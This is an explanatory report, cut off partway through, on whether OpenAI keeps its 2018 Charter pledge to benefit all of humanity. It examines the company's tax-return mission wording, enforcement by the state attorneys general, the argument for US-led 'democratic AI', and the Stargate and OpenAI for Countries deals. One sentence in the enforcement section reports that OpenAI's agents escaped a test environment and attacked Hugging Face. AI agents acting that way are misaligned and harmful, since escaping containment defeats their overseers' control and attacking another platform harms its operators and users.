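# OpenAI's "democratic AI" and its pledge to benefit all of humanity

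## What did OpenAI promise humanity in 2018, and does the promise still stand?

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and Altman is now its chief executive. In 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles, and pledged that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would benefit all of humanity. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

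Since July 2024, Altman and OpenAI's policy staff have also argued that the United States and its allies must lead in "democratic AI" so that authoritarian governments do not take the lead. They use the term for AI built and used according to democratic principles. This argument gives the leading role to one country and its allies, while the 2018 pledge is to all of humanity.

### The Charter's clauses on benefit

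OpenAI's Charter commits the company to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI will try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but it will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to do so. In principle, then, the company could keep its promise without ever building AGI. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, once made the same point when he said "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Legal scholars, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees later reminded the company of that remark in an open letter, Not For Private Gain (2025).

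Under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promises to use any influence it gains over the deployment of AGI "for the benefit of all", and to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It also says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary must put another party's interests first, as a trustee does for the heirs to an estate. OpenAI says it expects to need a great deal of money, and that it will work to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit.

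These broad promises leave a lot open. The Charter doesn't mention any country, either as a beneficiary or as a rival. It also doesn't define how to measure benefit, so free access to a chatbot might count, or a share of the profits, or a world in which everyone gains slightly and a few people gain enormously. The word "unduly" allows some concentration of power, but the Charter doesn't specify how much.

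The biggest gap is control. OpenAI settles who should gain from AGI but not who should decide how to build it, who may use it and on what terms. A single company, an alliance of democracies or a United Nations agency could each hold AGI on humanity's behalf under this wording, subject to whatever "unduly" rules out. An argument for US leadership is an argument about exactly this missing part. (The Charter's remaining clauses cover safety, technical leadership and cooperation, including a promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI.)

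### The mission in OpenAI's tax returns

US charities file an annual return, Form 990, on which they must describe their mission. The description carries some legal weight because the tax authority can use it to judge whether a charity still deserves its exemption. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) extracted OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024, which have six different wordings across nine returns.

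| Return for | Dropped | Added |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | (first version) | To "benefit humanity as a whole", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; to help the world build safe AI; to spread benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible; to share plans openly |
| 2018–2019 | Building AI "as part of a larger community"; sharing plans openly | Nothing |
| 2020 | "as a whole" | Nothing of substance |
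| 2021 | Helping the world build safe AI | Building "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; developing and deploying safe AI itself |
| 2022–2023 | Nothing of substance | "safely", as in AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | "safely" and every other mention of safety; freedom from the need for financial return; wide and even distribution | "artificial general intelligence"; "all of" before "humanity" |

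The returns support Willison's account. OpenAI's *Form 990 (2020)* (2021) omits the words "as a whole", and its *Form 990 (2023)* (2024) includes "safely benefits humanity". The return for 2024, which became public in November 2025, states in a single sentence that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

The press focused mostly on the loss of "safely". The word first appeared in OpenAI's filings in 2022, although they had included some phrase about safe AI from the start. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, incorrectly reported that the word had been in every earlier filing. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the deletion, warned that it would be difficult to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety when neither board's mission mentions it. Gioino also quotes OpenAI's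 explanation that the words and approach changed "to serve the same goal".

Until its 2023 return, OpenAI told the tax authority that it wanted the benefits of AI spread as widely and evenly as possible. Deleting that goal matters more for the all-humanity pledge than the other deletion, because the goal was the closest OpenAI came to a measure of benefit. An outsider can at least ask whether a distribution is even. The 2024 sentence covers "all of humanity" but sets a lower standard, since any benefit would satisfy it, however small or unevenly shared.

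The change was less abrupt than it looks, however. The same sentence had been in the Charter since 2018, and Not For Private Gain had already quoted it from the nonprofit's articles of incorporation in April 2025. OpenAI brought its tax form into line with its other documents rather than adopting a new purpose. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit now calls itself, still had the same sentence on its website in October 2026.

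### Who can enforce the pledge

A published statement of principles is, on its own, hard for an outsider to enforce in court. OpenAI gave the Charter more force in 2019, when it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital. Investors and employees signed agreements that the subsidiary's obligation to the Charter came first, even at the expense of their financial stake. OpenAI also capped investors' returns, with everything above the cap going to the nonprofit. If AGI proved as lucrative as the company expected, most of the money would go to the nonprofit, which had a duty to humanity.

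The promise has a firmer basis in charity law. The nonprofit's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and its directors owe their duties to that purpose. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises the charitable assets that OpenAI holds there. The power to enforce a promise to the whole world therefore rests with elected officials of two US states. In their agreement with OpenAI, California's lawyers recorded that OpenAI's charitable assets in the state "benefit the People of California", and much of the preamble concerns local jobs, offices and tax revenue.

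Both officials used this power when OpenAI set out to restructure. In December 2024 the company proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would have kept shares and a philanthropic programme but lost control. The open letter Not For Private Gain objected that only shareholders, who have strong reasons to favour profit, can sue the directors over that balance. After pressure from Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, OpenAI left the nonprofit in charge. It completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025.

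The new structure changed how much of OpenAI's money is meant for humanity. It removed the profit cap, and the Foundation instead holds about 26 per cent of the company, plus rights to more shares. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, argued that the exchange gives the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" and lets its wealth grow with the company's success. The holding was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), though the nonprofit gave away only about $41 million that year. Critics grant that the stake lets the Foundation start spending sooner. But the Foundation gave up the claim it would have had in the extreme case, where AGI produces more wealth than any company before it. The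 Charter was written with that case in mind.

In return for not objecting, the attorneys general obtained a list of commitments, most of them set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Several bear directly on the pledge:

- The company has the same mission as the nonprofit, and the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors.
- The company must publish the Charter as the description of the principles it will use to carry out the mission. Delaware's version is a little stronger, in that the company is to use those principles.
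- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The company must report publicly, at least once a year, on its progress toward the mission.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to any change in the company's mission. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco.

Since October 2025, the Charter has been more than a page on a company website, but the mission-only rule applies only to safety and security. It does not cover decisions about who benefits, such as where to build data centres, which governments to serve, or what to charge users in poor countries. In those decisions, the company's directors may weigh investors' returns in the ordinary way. The notice requirement covers the one-sentence mission but not the Charter's text, and the parties did not specify whether OpenAI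 may amend the Charter.

OpenAI can answer that the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the mission on every subject and can remove company directors who neglect it. How well this protects the mission depends on who the directors are, and nine of the Foundation's eleven also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a review that critics published in October 2026. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

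There is now some evidence against Weissman's view. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. In a compliance review, the coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) reported the testimony and found it encouraging but short on detail. Kolter's examples concern safety, though, not how benefits are distributed. The first annual report on the mission might fill that gap, but OpenAI had not yet published it in September 2026, about a month before the deadline.

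The attorneys general have said they will act if they must. Jennings has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom", which the coalition quoted in its Not For Private Gain update of November 2025. In September 2026 California announced an investigation, also on a safety matter, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

Kolter testified in a lawsuit that might have produced a ruling on the pledge itself. Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning the founding mission. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury never reached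 the question of whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission (Michigan Public, 2026), so the outcome is not evidence either way about whether OpenAI has kept its promise. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (Fortune, 2026).

### "Our principles" and the Charter

On 26 April 2026, two days before Musk arrived at court for the trial, OpenAI published a second statement of principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps the mission sentence and groups the company's commitments under five headings: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability.

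The 2026 text omits the fiduciary duty to humanity, the definition of AGI and most references to the term, which occurs twelve times in the Charter and only twice in this much longer document. Altman writes instead about AI that people already use and about superintelligence. He replaces the promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it with an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts". In 2018 OpenAI wrote about what it would "commit" to, while Altman writes more often about what the company wants and believes.

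But the new text also addresses who should control AI, which the Charter did not. Altman prefers a future in which people hold power "in a decentralized way" to one in which a few companies control superintelligence. He says OpenAI will resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few", and that key decisions about AI should come from "democratic processes" and "egalitarian principles", not from AI laboratories alone. In 2018 OpenAI promised only to avoid enabling uses that unduly concentrate power. Altman now includes companies like his own among those that might concentrate it.

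Altman also does not say whose democratic processes should decide, which is the question that matters most for a pledge to all of humanity. A vote in the US Congress would be democratic for Americans but would give no voice to people elsewhere who live with the result, many of whom have no democratic process of their own. He offers no mechanism that would bind OpenAI to such a decision.

Some press coverage treated the new text as a replacement for the Charter. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described Altman as rewriting the company's principles, and OpenAI's June policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) presented the five new principles as the company's guide to building AI and engaging in public policy. But the Charter was still online and unchanged in August 2026, and Not For Private Gain found it still there in September, with the promise to assist a rival intact. OpenAI has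 a good reason to leave it up, since taking it down would break the agreement with California.

Both texts probably still stand. The Charter has the legal backing, and the company now cites the five principles when it explains itself to governments. OpenAI has not explained how the two fit together. Altman promises in *Our principles* to be transparent about "when, how, and why" the company's operating principles change, but he does not mention the Charter there or explain why he leaves out the duty to humanity.

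Altman and Brockman formulated the promise again in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. The company's "core belief", they write, is that AI should maximise human empowerment and keep people in control of the future. They look at AI development through three lenses, "commercial, national, and human". Under the national lens, which the 2018 Charter did not have, they say that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

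## What does OpenAI mean by "democratic AI", and why would a US lead benefit everyone?

The Charter left open who should control advanced AI. Altman gave an answer in *Who will control the future of AI?*, a Washington Post op-ed of 25 July 2024. He described a choice between two worlds, with "no third option". In one, the United States and its allies build an AI that "spreads the technology's benefits and opens access to it". In the other, "nations or movements that don't share our values" use AI to entrench and extend their power.

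Altman pointed out that China aimed to lead in AI by 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had predicted the winner of the AI race would rule the world. The day before the op-ed appeared, he said more bluntly in an interview for Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* that the "small 'd' democratic" world needed to win.

To win, Altman wanted a US-led coalition of like-minded countries and a strategy in four steps. American companies should improve their security so that nobody steals their training data or model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. Government and industry should build far more data centres and power plants, since "infrastructure is destiny when it comes to AI". And Washington needed a "commercial diplomacy policy", with clear rules on which chips, data and code could leave the country. He expected the existing US lead to draw more countries into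 the coalition, and thought that giving their developers open-source models would "further bolster our advantage". (His fourth step concerned global norms and talks with China.)

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group for AI safety legislation, replied the same day in the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024). He agreed about cybersecurity and export controls, but called the safety part of the plan "vaporware" and said Altman was "just asking for investments that will benefit his business". The charge of self-interest is fair, since the first three steps would all bring OpenAI public support or new customers. Altman could still be right, because a policy can enrich a company and also be good for the world, but his stake in the plan is a reason to check the argument closely.

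### What counts as democratic

Altman didn't define democratic AI in the op-ed. A definition came in January 2025 with OpenAI's *AI in America*, the policy proposals known as the Economic Blueprint. OpenAI tied democratic AI to values that, in its view, the United States has always held, and listed three:

- an open market in which companies compete fairly;
- freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit, provided they follow clear safety standards and answer for it when they don't;
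- no use of AI by governments to gain power over their own people, or to coerce or threaten other countries.

OpenAI (2025) gave a shorter version in May 2025, when it launched OpenAI for Countries, its programme for foreign governments. This version kept the free market, the freedom of users and the ban on governments using AI "to amass control", but left out the ban on using it to coerce other states. OpenAI offered the list only as examples, so it may have cut this clause to save space. But no other clause would have limited how the leading country treats other countries.

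OpenAI did not restore it in the national security principles it published in July 2026. In those principles, OpenAI refuses to support war crimes, other gross violations of human rights, and mass domestic surveillance, which it defines as a government's surveillance of people within its own jurisdiction. But it does "not categorically exclude" offensive military operations.

Under the 2025 definitions, a country would have democratic AI if its companies competed, its users were free and its government didn't use the technology against its citizens. Neither definition requires that the public decide how companies build AI, or whether they build it at all, so a few executives could make every important decision. Most of what the definitions do require is liberal rather than democratic in the usual sense of the words, because it protects people from power but doesn't give them a share of it.

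In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres argues that AI companies praise democracy but have never asked the public whether it wants their products. Torres notes that Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a governance board, which it never did. Torres also believes that the public would vote to end the whole project, but the polling in the article doesn't show this. In one Pew survey, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned, but people can be concerned about AI without wanting to stop it.

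OpenAI's best answer is that the public should decide through its governments. Altman called for "democratic processes" in the company's 2026 principles, and by August he wanted government to hold the tools for slowing AI development and to decide whether to use them, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Democracies settle most questions through elected representatives, so this answer is reasonable, but only for people whose governments have a say.

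### Who is supposed to benefit

In the op-ed, Altman wanted AI to benefit "the most people possible". This is a weaker aim than the Charter's "all of humanity", because a plan could meet it while leaving out a billion people if there were no practical way to include them. OpenAI also used Altman's phrase in the Economic Blueprint, alongside a promise that AI would benefit "everyone", and described AI as a race that "America can and must win".

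Two months later, the emphasis became more American. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, sent the White House the company's proposals for a national AI plan on 13 March 2025. He began with President Trump's policy of sustaining "America's global dominance" in AI, and argued that the plan should secure US leadership and "a brighter future for all Americans". He returned to "AI that benefits everyone" at the end.

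Lehane also proposed keeping the three tiers into which the Biden administration had divided countries for exports of AI technology, but putting more countries in the top one.

| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| I | US allies, and low-risk countries that commit to democratic AI principles | No caps on computing power; security rules for data centres |
| II | Countries with a record of letting controlled chips or other US technology reach Tier III | Stricter security rules, with a route into Tier I |
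| III | China and "a small cohort" of countries aligned with it | No access to "democratic AI systems" |

Elsewhere in the submission, Lehane extends Tier III to any country under a US arms embargo. China alone has about 1.4 billion people, roughly a sixth of humanity, and they didn't choose their government in a free election. They are among the beneficiaries under the Charter, but Lehane excludes them from the market, which he defines as "the entire world less the PRC and its few allies".

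The sorting isn't strictly by democracy either. Lehane's wording puts American allies in Tier I, and a country falls into Tier II because of its smuggling record. Hendrix (2025) reported in *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"* that the Trump administration scrapped the Biden rule that May. Lehane's revision of the rule therefore never took effect, but it still shows whom OpenAI was prepared to exclude.

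OpenAI's later texts vary with their audience. In a May 2025 paper on security, OpenAI began with its mission to benefit all of humanity and then listed three principles for advancing it: keeping its technological lead, building a coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI", and keeping the most advanced AI infrastructure in America. A month later OpenAI (2025) promised that Stargate, its data-centre programme, would protect the national security of America and its allies. By June 2026 OpenAI was again framing its policy agenda around "all of humanity", without mentioning China.

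Companies tend to use the language of whoever they are lobbying, which probably explains much of the shift in wording. But Lehane attached rules to his statements about Americans and allies, and OpenAI did nothing comparable for its statements about humanity.

### Does the argument work?

The op-ed and the Economic Blueprint together contain an argument that would reconcile a US lead with the all-humanity pledge:

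1. Someone will lead in AI, either a US-led coalition or authoritarian states.
2. Authoritarian leaders would hoard the benefits and use AI to strengthen their power.
3. A US-led coalition would spread the benefits.
4. A US lead therefore serves humanity.

In the Blueprint, OpenAI summarized this as the belief that the more the US leads AI development, the more widely companies will deploy AI and "the more people will benefit".

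Altman's argument assumes that either the US or China will lead in AI. China plainly wants to lead, but that doesn't mean only two outcomes are possible. Hendrix notes that Europeans want their own technology and that India hopes to offer a third way. Nobody may lead by much, which would be more awkward for Altman. Lehane himself warned in March 2025 that the US lead was "not wide and is narrowing", and Axios reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had reached frontier-level performance by August 2026. If two blocs stay within a few months of each other, neither can decide alone whether the rest of the world gets access.

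OpenAI could reply that a short lead may become decisive once AI systems can improve themselves, which it expects to happen eventually. This may be right. Altman needs this or a similar argument to support the stark choice he presents in the op-ed, but he doesn't make the argument there.

Altman wrote that authoritarian regimes "will keep a close hold on" AI's scientific, medical and educational benefits. Chinese companies have since released many of their most capable models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that American companies of every size were adopting these models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best US systems.

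Airbnb uses customised Chinese models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of them. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

OpenAI noticed the change early. In July 2024, Altman worried that authoritarians would keep AI's benefits to themselves. By March 2025, Lehane was describing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available", and warning that its users would give up their privacy and security.

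The House committees call the free releases of Chinese models a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and note that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one embedded model. Chinese officials have also discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including open ones, but had not decided whether or when to do so, according to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

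The committees also raise security concerns, citing an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. Anyone can remove the safeguards from such a model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

Some of these replies are stronger than others. Beijing can stop the next release, but it can't recall weights that companies have already downloaded. Airbnb runs its copies on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. In the op-ed, Altman recommended that Washington seek influence through free models too. The danger from cyberattack tools is serious, but it comes from sharing a capability too freely, which is nearly the opposite of hoarding it.

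OpenAI has a better defence, which is that Chinese developers might share less if they took the lead. A company that is behind has good reason to give its models away, since that wins users, and it loses much of that reason once it is ahead. So the generosity of Chinese developers while they trail the US is weak evidence of what Beijing would allow if they led, and the reported talks suggest that it would allow less. But Altman's prediction as he stated it has turned out to be wrong, because he didn't limit it to that case. He wrote that authoritarian regimes would hoard the benefits, and added "If they manage to take the lead" only in the next sentence, which is about forced data-sharing and cyberweapons.

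As evidence that the US would share its AI, OpenAI can point to ChatGPT, which is free and had more than 400 million users worldwide by March 2025. American companies also have a commercial interest in selling to as many countries as they can. Altman told a Senate committee in May 2025 that "we want the whole world on the US stack", from chips to applications.

But a US lead also lets the US government withhold advanced AI from foreigners. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, to keep foreign nationals away from its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, The Straits Times reported. The government later lifted the controls on Fable, but in early July only some trusted US organisations could use Mythos.

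That June, OpenAI restricted one of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). By mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from both developers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

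These limits show that other countries' access to AI can depend on a decision in Washington. They don't show a plan to keep AI's benefits in the US, because Washington had security reasons for them and quickly relaxed one. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists its early partnerships for trusted access to cyber-defence tools, which are with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and EU institutions. The list includes no country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

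The argument also assumes that the United States will meet OpenAI's own standard for democratic AI. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford scholar and former member of the European Parliament whom Hendrix quotes, argues that US technology companies, by supporting the Trump administration, are helping to undo an international order based on law and democracy. OpenAI concedes in its national security principles that powerful AI in the hands of "any government" risks concentrating power. It promises to help courts, auditors and legislators oversee how agencies use its models, and says it may end a partnership with a government that persistently departs from the principles. It makes no exception for the United States, but doesn't explain whether its case for US leadership would still hold if the US government did so.

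**From a US lead to everyone's benefit.** Even if every earlier step held, together they would establish at most that a US lead is better than an authoritarian one. Most people could still end up with very little under a US lead.

OpenAI makes its strongest case in its national security principles, where it says that "our duty is to all of humanity" and that its interests are therefore broader than any one government's. It works with the United States and its allies first because the balance of power could turn against human rights and the rule of law everywhere if authoritarian states had advanced AI and democracies didn't. This argument doesn't depend on predicting that anyone would hoard AI or on trusting the United States to be generous with it. But it supports a more modest policy than the lasting lead Altman and Lehane asked for, because democracies could protect that balance by keeping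 level with their rivals.

### Means, replacement or condition

OpenAI presents the US lead as a means of benefiting everyone. In May 2025 it wrote that democratic principles spread AI's benefits broadly and "help advance our mission". In its security paper that month, it stated the mission first and presented US leadership as the way to advance it. If the lead is only a means, there should be some circumstance in which OpenAI would give it up for a better means, but OpenAI doesn't name one in any of these texts.

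A harsher reading is that national advantage has replaced the original aim. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, came close to this view in *On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint* (2025). He accused OpenAI of jingoism and concluded that it wanted public money and no enforceable limits on its conduct. He particularly disliked a proposal to exempt companies from state safety rules if they joined a voluntary federal testing scheme. Yet he agreed with most of OpenAI's actual proposals, including sharing security information with AI companies.

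Mowshowitz's evidence is mostly about rhetoric. Lehane's submission supports this reading better because its main promise is to Americans, but OpenAI's return to "all of humanity" in 2026 counts against the reading.

The remaining possibility is that anyone can benefit, but only if their government joins the coalition. This fits OpenAI's concrete proposals best. Under Lehane's tiers, a government could gain access by accepting democratic AI principles and guarding American chips. In the Economic Blueprint, OpenAI proposed a "Compact for AI" that would give US allies and partners easier access to capital and supply chains in return for common security standards. OpenAI's 2026 principles are stricter about national security work, for which an alliance with the United States "is not enough on its own" and OpenAI will also consider democratic government and human rights.

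There is a humane case for such conditions. A repressive government could use advanced chips and models against its own citizens, so withholding this technology may protect them. That is a good reason to withhold surveillance systems and the computing power to run them, but a much weaker reason to withhold an AI medical assistant or tutor. Lehane proposed no exception for either.

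## Whom do Stargate and OpenAI for Countries serve?

Lehane's tiers never took effect, but OpenAI has since signed contracts in the name of democratic AI. The largest are for Stargate, its data-centre programme. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), published the day after President Trump's inauguration, described a new venture that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure in the United States, all of it for OpenAI's use.

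OpenAI, the software company Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank, and MGX provided Stargate's first equity. SoftBank took charge of the finances and OpenAI of operations, while Arm, Microsoft and Nvidia joined as technology partners. MGX is an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025). Stargate, which was meant to secure American leadership, therefore had money from an unelected monarchy from the start.

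OpenAI promised that Stargate would create hundreds of thousands of American jobs, help reindustrialise the country and bring "massive economic benefit for the entire world". The announcement ended with OpenAI's usual hope that AGI would benefit all of humanity. Americans could check whether the jobs arrived, but OpenAI didn't explain how people in other countries would benefit.

*Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (June 2025), OpenAI's paper for American and European policymakers, argues that everyone contributes to AI's outputs through the data that companies train it on, so "everyone should benefit from them, as well". It suggests training academies at Stargate sites, computing grants for nearby researchers and start-ups, and local "AI trusts" that would share a site's profits with its neighbours, much as Alaska shares its oil revenue with residents. All of these schemes favour people who live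 near an American data centre, but by OpenAI's reasoning, a writer in Nairobi whose work helped train the model has as good a claim to benefit as a resident of Abilene, Texas.

### What Stargate has built

Progress was slow at first. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* cited a report that the joint venture had signed no contracts, and that Oracle and OpenAI were building without SoftBank. By April 2026, in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI was using the name Stargate for its whole "long-term effort" to obtain computing power. It announced there that it had already passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

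In the same month, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *OpenAI Stargate* that only 0.3 gigawatts of capacity were running, all of it in Abilene, with six more US sites under construction. By November, Abilene had grown to 0.8 gigawatts, with computing power equal to about a million Nvidia H100 chips and a capital cost of $31.2 billion, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

Other sites are further behind. One in Milam County, Texas, had no power in July, though Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* projects 0.86 gigawatts there. A site in New Mexico was still under construction in September. In November, Texas permitted a 2.6-gigawatt gas plant for a third Texan campus, as Thomas (2026) reported in the Cleanview newsletter. Stargate is nearly two years into its four-year plan, and Abilene's cost is about 6 per cent of the planned $500 billion, though the partners have also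 spent money on unfinished sites. Epoch AI still expects the seven sites to exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029.

The location of these sites is weak evidence of who benefits, because a model running in Abilene, Texas, can answer a question from Lagos. Location matters more for control, because the US government has authority over what happens in Abilene, while people in Lagos have none.

### The terms of OpenAI for Countries

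OpenAI for Countries, launched in May 2025, was partly a response to governments that wanted Stargates of their own. OpenAI set a goal of ten projects for the first phase and offered each partner a package:

- a data centre inside the country, so that its data can stay there;
- a version of ChatGPT adapted to its language and culture, for use in health care, education and public services;
- security and safety controls that OpenAI would keep developing;
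- a national start-up fund, with money from local investors and OpenAI.

In return, the partner would help pay for its own infrastructure and invest in the global Stargate project, "and thus in continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI would work with the US government, which controls exports of advanced chips, to decide where its technology could go, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025).

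Ten days later, OpenAI published a security paper that limits its offer to partners. Its principle is to keep the most advanced AI infrastructure in America, so OpenAI doesn't intend to put its best data centres in a partner country, however much that country spends. OpenAI also reserves the right to approve everyone who gets access to its models, and warns that some advanced models may be too risky for some locations.

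There are sound reasons for these rules, since a thief who copied a model's weights could remove its safeguards, and not every government can protect a data centre against spies. But a partner gets much less independence than the word "sovereignty" in OpenAI's launch text suggests. It can keep its citizens' data at home, while OpenAI controls the model and Washington can block the chips. The limits on GPT-5.6 in June 2026 showed the risk of this dependence. The Trump administration wanted access approved customer by customer, Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*.

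### Who has joined

By early 2026 eleven countries had joined OpenAI for Countries, according to MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Partners With UAE And 10 Other Nations In Global AI Push*, and more have followed. Few of them received everything it offers. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs the programme, widened it to include education, health and disaster response. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) lists the first education partners as seven countries and CRUI, the association of Italian university rectors.

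Chile, the newest partner, signed a non-binding memorandum in November 2026. It covers training for civil servants and help for start-ups, according to *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026). It contains no commitment to invest or buy, so Chile, at least, has not had to help fund American leadership in AI. The US Commerce Department supports the deal through a programme that promotes American AI exports.

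The Stargate UK project has gone badly. *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI apparently never visited a key site before announcing the project, and that an earlier investigation had found a scaffolding yard where the supercomputer was meant to stand. Pavlo Doroshenko reported on Gagadget, a minor Ukrainian technology site, that OpenAI and Nvidia were abandoning the project, but a single article there is weak evidence.

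The table shows how the Economist Intelligence Unit's 2024 Democracy Index rates the main partners. The index scores countries on elections, civil liberties and the working of government. "Democracy" here means any country the index classifies as a full or flawed democracy.

| Partner | What OpenAI provides or has promised | Democracy Index | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Stargate data centre; AI for education | Authoritarian | MENA Startup Digest; Osborne |
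| Jordan, Kazakhstan | AI for education | Authoritarian | Osborne |
| Estonia, Slovakia, Italy, Trinidad and Tobago | AI for education | Democracy | Osborne |
| Singapore | AI for education | Democracy | OpenAI |
| Greece | AI tools for secondary schools; help for start-ups | Democracy | OpenAI |
| Ireland | Help for small firms and founders | Democracy | OpenAI |
| Australia | Local AI infrastructure; skills training | Democracy | OpenAI |
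| United Kingdom | Stargate data centres | Democracy | Stan |
| Malta | Free ChatGPT Plus for citizens | Democracy | Constantin |
| Chile | Civil-service training; help for start-ups | Democracy | Constantin |

OpenAI also announced projects in Norway, Germany and South Korea in 2025, so most of its partners are democracies. Three are not, and the one with the largest project abroad is among them. (The choice of index makes a small difference. Freedom House, an American research group, rated both Jordan and Singapore "partly free" in 2025.)

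The list fits Lehane's tiers much better than it fits any measure of democracy. Maginative's *OpenAI Launches Global Initiative to Spread 'Democratic AI' Infrastructure* noted that OpenAI had counted nearly every country outside China's circle as democratically aligned.

But the breadth suits the pledge to benefit all of humanity. A pupil in Jordan or Kazakhstan is as much a part of humanity as one in Estonia, and keeping AI tutors from her would punish her for a government she didn't choose. A school project also gives her government little new power, which makes it easier to defend than Stargate UAE.

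### Stargate UAE

The UAE and its American partners announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi during Trump's visit in May 2025. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion. The campus is led by G42, an Emirati company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and its president's brother. To get Nvidia's chips and other US technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

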